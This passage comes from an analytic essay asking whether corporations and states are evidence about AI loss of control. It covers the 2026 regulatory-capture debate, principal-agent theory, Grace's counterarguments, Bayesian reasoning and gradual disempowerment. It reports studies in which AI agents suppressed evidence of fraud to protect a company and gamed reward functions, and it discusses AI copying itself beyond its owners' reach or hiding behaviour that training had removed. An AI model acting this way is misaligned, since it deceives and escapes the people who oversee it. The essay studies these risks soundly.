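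Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there could be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. A critic may reasonably read their paper with that in mind, but should then check whether its examples hold up, as the Californian one does.

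### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics of the AI companies describe two forms of it, in which the companies would behave in opposite ways. In the first, which O'Sullivan and Kayser-Bril expect, companies use talk of catastrophe to escape binding law and police themselves. In the second, the rules act as a barrier to entry, and big companies welcome expensive ones because small rivals can't afford to follow them. An audit costing a few million dollars could put a start-up out of business but would only be a nuisance to Google.

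The events of 2026 fit the first form badly. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies that build the most advanced models. They wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026, for Pachocki), so the letter wasn't a staff protest against management. But it proposed no particular rule, and it is hard to say whom it would favour.

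On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace and said they would put safety before growth, even at a cost (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", had bluntly told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability to discipline them, rather than a system of government approval. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

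Sacks's challenge is a good one, since someone who really believes that a product might escape human control can stop making it. The usual reply, which appears in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A frightened company and a cynical one would therefore both keep building and both ask for a law, so asking for one doesn't reveal much about a company's sincerity. Liability works well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it is a poor remedy for loss of control because a court can only award damages afterwards, when people may no longer be able to sue.

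The charge of regulatory capture also comes from the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was too weak, while Sacks objected that it would reach too far. The bill classed a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies that really are at the frontier, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

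Both complaints can be right, because a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, and rules that cover many companies can still require too little of the few with the most dangerous models. Such a law would burden small companies while large ones complied easily, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended this.

In November Amodei made further proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". But they took the companies at their word and wrote that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other".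 Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies just want to block new competitors.

Some parts of the plan could do that more than others. Rich companies can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, so these requirements could keep newcomers out if the threshold is low. But the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, since it gives other companies two or three months to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it. Other Anthropic requests suit the company better. Willison quotes a call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. There may be security reasons for such a crackdown, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

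If the warnings are meant to win favours in Washington, they haven't worked very well so far. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found in October that lawmakers were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the November proposals. This failure doesn't rule out a self-interested motive, but the evidence from 2026 supports a narrower charge than Sacks's: an AI company has been drafting the law for its own industry, and on Sacks's reading the draft would have burdened smaller rivals. That is a good reason for Congress to have someone else write the bill, but not to conclude that there is nothing to regulate.

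### Motives and truth

The claim about purpose is the hardest to test. O'Sullivan says that the shift of attention is "neither accidental nor benign". His best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, over doubts about his candour. Employees who had joined a company with a mission to benefit humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit. The episode does show that financial pressure and pressure from staff overcame the board. But the outcome would have been the same if everyone involved had sincerely feared AI and found their own incentives too strong, and people who worry about a takeover have good reason to find that alarming.

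Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it than that they plotted it. He also remarks that the nuclear industry, which knows a lot about catastrophic risk, always played down the danger of its reactors. He means this contrast to show how cunning the AI companies are, but it could equally suggest that they are frightened, since an industry that wants to be left alone doesn't normally announce that its product may kill everyone.

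Most of the industry did not say so either. When Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from AI than any other, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. If doomsday talk were simply good for business, both men would have had reason to encourage it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in January that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". O'Sullivan could reply that this is just how a reluctant guardian would talk. But if the theory treats silence about danger as a cover-up and a warning as a strategy, nothing an executive says could count against it.

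Even if every executive who has warned of a takeover did it for money, that would not settle whether a takeover is likely, and neither does Chiang's charge of projection. If a roofer tells you that your roof is about to collapse, you have reason not to take his word for it, because he sells roofs. You might ask a surveyor, or climb up and look, but the roofer's income has no bearing on whether the beams are rotten. In the same way, an executive's motive affects how much weight his word deserves, but the arguments and evidence still need to be assessed. Some of the people making those arguments have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely.

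Price (2023), a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, goes further in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and argues that the burden of proof lies on those who dismiss the danger. He criticizes a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. He reasons that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

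Price suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. The median researcher in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, which is half a million times Price's limit. The 5% figure is a guess, but even a thousandth of it would be 500 times the limit. Dismissing the danger therefore requires showing that it is extremely unlikely, and casting doubt on the people who warn of it doesn't show that.

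One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny chances of enormous disasters matter, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He might have stressed more that the principle only helps decide when to take a risk seriously. It doesn't determine how much money to spend on the risk or which law to pass, and it is no reason to let Anthropic write the law. The principle also applies to AI Now's concern. If AI could let a few people rule everyone else permanently, that would be a large enough disaster to justify a low bar for taking the risk seriously.

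### Taking both seriously

AlgorithmWatch holds a more moderate position than Kayser-Bril's article suggests. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the only focus. They mainly oppose longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Under longtermism, they explain, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their human rights. They say that work on present harms and work on future harms could in principle inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always gives the same answer.

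Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities in these calculations are expert opinions about something that has never happened, unlike frequencies measured by tossing a coin many times. Price would reply that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that someone had to decide whether to launch. Loi and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that the calculations leave things out. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves governments unable to cooperate against a grave threat. This route to disaster seems to them as plausible as misaligned AI, and they think it gets less attention because it is harder to model.

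These critics also say that longtermists conveniently worry about risks that don't threaten anyone's current business. That claim was easier to defend in 2025, before the head of Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to stop his company's training runs. The critics' objection to counting future generations doesn't apply to warnings like Christiano's, which concern people who are already alive.

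## The view that existing institutions are evidence about future AI

Chiang saw badly behaved companies as a reason to stop worrying about an AI takeover. Some people who worry about a takeover draw the opposite lesson. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Its employees breathed the same air as everyone else, and most of them presumably wanted it clean, yet the company kept selling the cars. If an organisation full of people can behave like this, a powerful system with no people in it might behave worse.

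The inference has four steps:

1. Companies and governments consist of people, most of whom care about others.
2. These institutions still pursue narrow targets, such as profit or economic growth, in ways that hurt people.
3. Some of their members limit the damage by refusing orders, leaking documents or resigning.
4. An AI system has no such members, so it may pursue a narrow target further than any institution has.

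This view requires only that companies and AI be alike in whatever makes companies do harm, not that a company already be a kind of AI. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* describes three reactions to the likeness. Some people conclude that companies need much tighter control. Others reply that companies have made humanity far richer with fairly minor side effects, so a misaligned superintelligence can't be so bad. A third group, with whom Miles sympathizes most, hopes to learn how to control AI from the ways societies control companies. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing why companies do harm.

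### Why delegation goes wrong

The usual explanation is the principal-agent problem. When a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more, it is difficult to get the agent to serve the principal's interests. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, can see the new kitchen but not the wiring behind the plaster. Shareholders have the same trouble with managers, and voters with ministers.

In theory, a contract could solve the problem by setting the agent's reward for every possible action in every possible situation, so that the agent always did best by doing what the principal wanted. Economists call this a complete contingent contract. Every real contract is incomplete because there are too many situations to list, people can't foresee most of them, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe.

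Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that designers of AI systems are in the same position, and LaCroix and Bengio (2020) build on their work in *Learning from Learning Machines*. Many AI systems learn by trying to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores what they do. Designers can't give the right score to every action in every situation either, so a system can earn a high score by doing something its designers never thought to penalise.

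Law and custom fill the gaps in people's contracts. A builder's contract probably doesn't forbid knocking down the neighbour's wall to get a van through, but the builder knows not to do it, and a court would agree. A machine that follows only its reward function has nothing to fill the gaps in that function, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can count a community's disapproval against an action.

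Gaps matter more when there is strong pressure to score well. LaCroix and Bengio describe a company as solving a mathematical problem:

maximise R(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is what the company does, R(x) is its profit, and g(x) is the amount by which it exceeds a legal limit. In the simplest problems of this kind, if the company could earn more without the limit, its most profitable lawful choice is at the limit. LaCroix and Bengio take lobbying as strong evidence that companies could earn more without some of their limits. A factory allowed to release up to ten tonnes of a chemical each year will therefore tend to release about ten tonnes. If legislators should have set the limit at five tonnes, or forgot about a second chemical, the factory will do harm without breaking the law. An AI system that maximises a score under a list of rules would behave the same way.

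*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of how the law of agency applies to AI, cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who called alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". It also quotes a 2022 conference paper on AI agents, which found that more capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward but did worse at what the designers wanted. This finding supports step 4 better than corporate scandals do, because it comes from AI systems and shows the gap between the stated reward and the designers' goals widening as agents become more capable.

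The mechanism may differ between institutions and AI, however. A builder skimps on wiring because he wants to keep the money. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also says that alignment problems arise whenever a principal delegates a task, but holds that artificial agents have no intrinsic values, only stand-in objectives that people design. If so, AI systems share the problem of incomplete instructions but not the problem of a selfish agent. Defenders of the standard argument would answer that training can produce goals that nobody designed, which may be right but can't be established from the history of companies.

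AI systems may also be better than contracts at filling gaps. Programmers failed for decades to write down the rules of translation. Deep learning, which trains large networks on examples, then produced good translations without written rules. LaCroix and Bengio conclude that companies, too, might behave better under broad principles than under precise rules. Deep learning's success at translation also gives some reason for hope about AI, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has probably learned most of the terms that contracts leave out. However, it may not act on those terms under pressure.

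### Grace's reversal of the argument

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses the same comparison to argue against the standard case for existential risk from AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) restates that case with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would want, and one that pursues only revenue may be useful for a while and then harm society once it has enough influence. Companies can also do things that no individual can, so we should expect them to gradually gain power until humans have lost control of the future.

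Hardly anyone believes this last part. Grace says that the problems the argument raises about companies are real, but that people don't generally consider them a threat to human existence. If the reasoning leads to a false conclusion about companies, it may also do so about AI, a flaw philosophers call proving too much.

Grace anticipates the obvious answer that something about companies makes them safer. They consist of humans, who can rein them in to some degree. They may also not be smart enough to take over, or may not pursue one goal consistently enough. She replies that the argument about AI must then mention these things and show that AI will be different.

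Miles's video addresses whether companies are smart enough. A company can design a better rocket than any one engineer by dividing the work among specialists, but it can't divide up the work of having a single brilliant idea. Miles simulated a team whose members each suggest one idea, with quality averaging 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 20, and who then pick the best. He reports that the best idea from a hundred people is only about 25% better than one person's, and the best from a thousand about 35% better. These figures look too low for that spread, since the exact answers are nearer 50% and 65%, but each additional person still adds less than the one before. The model favours companies because it assumes that the team always recognises its best idea. In one of its 2016 games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that a committee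 of experts would almost certainly have rejected. The move looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be close to decisive.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar conclusion using Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). Companies come closest to the collective type, in which many ordinary minds work together. An AI system might be superintelligent in all three ways.

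This partly meets Grace's demand, but it changes the argument. The danger now comes only from AI that can outdo whole organisations of people. Evidence that anyone will build such AI has to come from AI itself, because no fact about companies shows it.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Grace chose the weaker kind of institution. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times, and some have caused disasters for huge numbers of people. Companies might have done the same if they had been the most powerful organisations, and they haven't partly because no government would let them keep nuclear weapons.

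The history of the East India Company supports this reply. The company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British state took over in 1858. Companies have stayed under control partly because something more powerful could restrain them, and there might be nothing powerful enough to restrain a sufficiently capable AI system. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. The forum post leaves open whether the record of governments supports the standard argument or undermines it.

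Grace ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but says she can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her objection works well against people who have concluded from general premises about goals and power that doom is certain.

### Which likenesses count

Grace and her opponents both argue by analogy, and philosophers have developed ways to test such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities doesn't work. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

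Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required that the features shared in an analogy cause the outcome in the familiar case, and that the two cases have no known essential difference. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Paul Bartha later loosened her rule. He requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the familiar case, though not necessarily a known causal one, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case.

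The harm that companies do makes it reasonable to expect that some AI systems will cut corners and exploit loopholes. Incomplete instructions and strong pressure to hit a target help cause that harm, and AI systems can have both features.

Loss of control is a much harder conclusion to draw from companies, because no company has ever permanently escaped everyone's control. There is therefore no known cause of that outcome to look for in AI. Anyone who uses Volkswagen as evidence that AI could take over has to show that AI lacks something that has held companies back.

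That also answers the complaint that believers in the risk seem to call companies similar to AI when companies behave badly, but different from AI when explaining why companies haven't destroyed the world. This is consistent only if the differences remove restraints that hold companies back. The table compares six of these differences. "Strengthens" means the difference makes serious trouble from AI more likely than the record of institutions would suggest.

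| Property | Companies | States | AI systems | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on human workers | Complete until now | Complete until now | Partial, and falling | Strengthens |
| Speed | Slow to react | Slow to react | Can react faster than people | Strengthens |
| Copying | Can't copy staff | Can't copy officials | Can run many identical copies | Mostly strengthens |
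| Internal dissent | Staff can refuse, leak or resign | Officials and soldiers can refuse | Models can refuse, but often don't | Strengthens |
| Legal correction | Courts can fine or dissolve them | They make their own laws | Courts can reach only the owners, but engineers can retrain or shut down a system | Weakens while owners are in control, strengthens if they lose it |
| Ability to act as one | Limited by rival interests | Limited by rival interests | Copies may share a goal, but teams coordinate badly | Unclear |

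The most important difference is that institutions depend on human workers. A company that made the planet uninhabitable would lose its staff and customers, and a ruler needs soldiers who will obey. Even the most callous institution has had to keep enough people alive and reasonably healthy to run it. AI could remove that need, as Runciman fears. It hasn't yet, because AI systems rely on people to make their chips and keep the electricity on. Grace adds that people own AI systems and collect the money the systems earn, so a system doesn't become powerful just by being useful. This difference strengthens the inference much more for future AI than for today's AI.

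Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to react. A hard disk sent by post carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive, while even a slow internet connection delivers its first piece of data almost at once. Like the posted disk, companies get through a great deal of work but are slow to react, because they can't react faster than the people in them. Miles thinks this is a large part of why even governments sometimes catch up with companies. An AI system could do as much work as a company and still react in a fraction of a second.

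Copying adds to this, and it bears on Grace's argument that people owe most of their power to society rather than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever scientist. One AI system slightly cleverer than a person should therefore be much weaker than a large company. But a developer with enough computers can run a great many copies of a system, and together they could be more like the hundred thousand than like von Neumann. Copying also helps the people in charge in ways that would be impossible with a company like Volkswagen. They can give the same model the same test thousands of times before releasing it, and go back to an older version if the new one misbehaves.

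*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) provides direct evidence about dissent. It tested 16 advanced models as agents whose job was to maximise a company's profit. In a majority of instances, the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. Human employees cover up crimes too, so the finding would be more useful alongside the rate for people in the same position. The agents' behaviour also suggests too much obedience rather than rebellion. The finding still supports step 4, because a company that replaced its staff with such agents would lose many of its potential whistleblowers.

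The people giving orders may behave worse as well. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. People induced more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do, much as a manager can get employees to lie by setting a target and ignoring how they meet it.

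Companies are legal persons, so a court can fine or dissolve them. States are harder to correct because they make their own laws, and Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that this would make a superintelligence run by a government much more hazardous than one run by a company. AI systems have no legal personality, and Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds that neither the practical reasons for granting it, such as accountability, nor the moral ones are yet strong enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems could hold property, partly because the law could then confiscate the assets of a misaligned one and close it down. Critics worry that this would give a deceptive system resources it couldn't otherwise easily get.

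However, courts can already punish the owners of an AI system, and its engineers can retrain it or switch it off, changing it far more thoroughly than any judge can change a company. The system can't challenge them in court. As long as people can do this, AI is easier to correct than Volkswagen was, which weakens the inference from institutions to AI. But these corrections depend on control of the system, and fining the owners wouldn't restore that control if the system had copied itself to computers they couldn't reach.

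The last property is the ability to act as a single agent. Executives worry about prison and their reputations, and departments compete for money. A board might ruin a river for profit, but it wouldn't vote for a plan that killed the directors and their families. Copies of a single AI model might have no such conflicts. Grace doubts that AI systems will necessarily be this single-minded. She describes systems that work towards a goal in the ways they were built to, without seizing every opportunity to advance it, and thinks customers may prefer them because they are easier to live with.

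So far, AI teams have some of the faults of human ones. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team and gave them 12 tasks. The teams were better than single agents at reaching business goals but worse at following the ethical standards set for the models. Agents that worked on one small part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. This is the corporate pattern of step 2 without any people. The teams also coordinated imperfectly, which would make a secret joint plan harder to carry out.

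### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The result depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

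The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose Ana has never heard of a corporate scandal and thinks there is a 0.20 chance that advanced AI poses a real risk of loss of control. She then learns that companies often hurt people in pursuit of profit. She would expect this with probability 0.95 if the AI risk is real, since powerful systems would then tend to be hard to align. But she would still expect it with probability 0.90 if the risk isn't real, because greed and weak regulation are enough to explain it.

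0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

Her estimate hardly changes. Now suppose she sees something she would expect with probability 0.60 if the risk is real and 0.20 if it isn't.

0.60 × 0.20 / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

This evidence more than doubles her estimate, even though she was less sure of seeing it in either case.

Corporate misbehavior is weak evidence because people on both sides expect it. Chiang and Alexander largely agree about how companies behave but disagree about AI. More scandals add little because anyone who knows about Volkswagen and the tobacco industry already expects the next one. Ten scandals would take Ana to about 0.30 only if each were independent of the others.

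Grace's evidence is also weak when used this way. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.98 to companies not having destroyed humanity if AI is safe, and 0.90 if AI is dangerous. The second number is still high because the danger would come from abilities that companies lack. Learning that companies haven't destroyed humanity then lowers her probability that AI is dangerous only from 0.20 to about 0.19. Someone who thought that companies and AI were alike in every important way should lower their estimate much more, which is why the differences in the table matter.

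Real people aren't in Ana's position, since they knew about corporate scandals long before they thought about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difficulty for treating any analogy as confirmation, because evidence that someone has already taken into account can't raise a probability again. An analogy can still help someone choose a prior, by showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously. Institutions can do this for the idea that AI might escape control, but better evidence has to come from situations in which the two sides predict different outcomes.

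The experiment by Shen and colleagues is a step in that direction, since one might have expected a team of well-trained models to behave at least as well as one model alone. But it concerned business ethics, so it provides little evidence about whether people could regain control of such a team. Researchers could learn more by giving successive generations of models the same task and incomplete instructions, and measuring whether the more capable models depart further from what people wanted. They could also give human and AI staff the same chance to profit from a crime and compare how many refuse.

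The most informative evidence would be about correction, because loss of control means that correction has failed. Developers could train a system to stop doing something that helps it reach its target, then observe it when it has no sign of being tested. If more capable systems increasingly returned to the old behaviour and hid it, without being told to succeed at all costs, that would be hard to explain as ordinary corporate greed. With the same invented numbers, 0.60 and 0.20, a proper search that found no such behaviour should lower Ana's estimate from 0.20 to about 0.11.

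## The view that concentration today helps cause loss of control later

Companies' past behaviour may be a poor guide to how AI will behave, but companies and governments still decide who builds AI, how fast they build it, and who gets to object. A few powerful organisations could therefore make loss of control more likely, even if they don't resemble AI.

Existential risk researchers would call this a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being one itself. Their usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could push the countries involved to build and use far worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI that already existed. They argued that such AI could add to existential risk by changing who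 has power over whom, even if nobody ever built AGI.

### From rivalry to cut corners

Large technology companies can resist governments. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law to make Google and Facebook pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides then reached an agreement.

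AI also gives states more power over their citizens, mainly through surveillance, which has spread in democracies as well as autocracies. Companies supply much of the equipment. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments, and its staff advised officers on how to persuade hesitant residents to share footage.

The relation between rival states matters most for loss of control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a path with four steps:

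1. Governments come to see AI as a contest. China published a national plan for AI in 2017, and an American government commission later warned that the country's technological predominance was "under threat".
2. Each side treats the other's progress as a reason to speed up, and agreements between them become harder to reach.
3. Developers skimp on safety precautions, because a careful developer may finish second.
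4. The habit lasts until someone builds AGI, and its makers put it to use before they have aligned it.

The start of this path is publicly documented. AI companies faced a prisoner's dilemma in 2026, which is a commercial version of the pressure to speed up, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already noted that companies might race each other too. They give less support for the third step, saying only that developers may have an incentive to cut corners. The last step follows only if this habit of cutting corners lasts until AGI arrives and people can't correct the resulting system once it is running.

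Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also drew a diagram of all their paths, and it is a problem for the view that concentration as such would cause a future loss of control. Of the three relations, only rivalry between states has an arrow leading directly to unaligned AGI. The arrow from surveillance leads to permanent repressive regimes, and the one from corporate lobbying leads to worse political decisions, which could make any disaster harder to prevent, including unaligned AGI. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, which would be an example of such a decision if opposition from Google, OpenAI and Meta changed his mind.

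The danger on this path also depends on a few powerful organisations racing each other, so it would shrink if they merged or agreed to slow down.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled and each one did what its owner asked. Their argument consists of six claims:

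1. The economy, culture and states shape everyone's future, and at present they are fairly well aligned with what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people entirely.
3. If AI takes over more of the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
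4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may be better than people at earning the rewards, which makes the harm worse.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into favourable laws, and the laws into more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

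Coffee is their example of alignment that nobody planned. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, have built a system that delivers it. The customer can pay because their own work is valuable to someone else. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

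Concentrated power speeds this up. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion, which allows them to replace more people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, so its leaders' good intentions may not help much. However, the first to gain would probably be people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone.

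Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to fix another, as many people would expect governments to do, can simply move the problem. Suppose that a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. Citizens would then depend on the government for everything, and because it would no longer depend on their work or taxes, they would have to trust it to stay generous.

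### Something left to lose

The whole argument depends on the first claim. Kulveit and colleagues use "fairly aligned" to mean that institutions broadly give people what they want, though not in every case. They take no position on whether the institutions are just. Like Runciman, they think people have influence over institutions that need them, in this case as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

This conflicts with the view that corporations and states are already machines that have escaped human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect the replacement of human workers to change almost everything, but it would change little if people had already lost control of the institutions they work for.

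A critic of corporations could accept a milder version of both views. The fourth claim includes the concession that existing systems reward some harmful behaviour, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and culture. But the critic would have to concede that workers, customers and voters still restrain companies significantly. The dispute would then be about how much influence people have left, which would need to be measured.

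The premise that being needed helps people is plausible but incomplete. Slave plantations depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and gave them no say, so being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in rich democracies, because they vote and because younger people care about them and expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from institutions that grew up around a working population. Even if so, their example of two causes working together doesn't show how far voting would weaken once workers were no longer needed.

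### How good is the comparison with oil states?

The best real-world test may be rentier states, which live mainly on income from abroad, usually from oil, and need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments are freer to ignore the public. These governments can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing out the money, and people who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

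Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, look at how a state would come to resemble an oil state. Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, and they shrink when machines replace workers. The paper borrows a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes:

largest labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

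α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε describes how strongly taxable earnings respond to tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income and about 18% when it receives 80%.

Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison when they say that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and spend oil money on schools and hospitals, but their citizens cannot vote out their rulers. The two countries are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while losing their influence.

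It is also hard to tell how much oil explains a country's form of government. Saudi Arabia and Oman were monarchies before they exported oil, so oil may have preserved their form of government without creating it. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while its government relied largely on oil revenue, and Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a country with strong institutions could keep them after its government stopped needing most people's taxes.

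The danger from AI is greater in one respect, though. Oil states still need people to serve as police officers, soldiers and officials, and a government with enough capable AI might not. The comparison supports the claim that governments can become less responsive when they need their citizens less, but there is no example yet of a government that hardly needs people at all.

It also raises a difficulty for the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a surcharge on the tokens (pieces of text) that a model processes for its final customers. The tax would replace lost revenue, but it would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on anyone's work. Unlike oil income, this income would require domestic customers to buy AI services, so the government would at least need them to have money to spend.

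### Many small shocks

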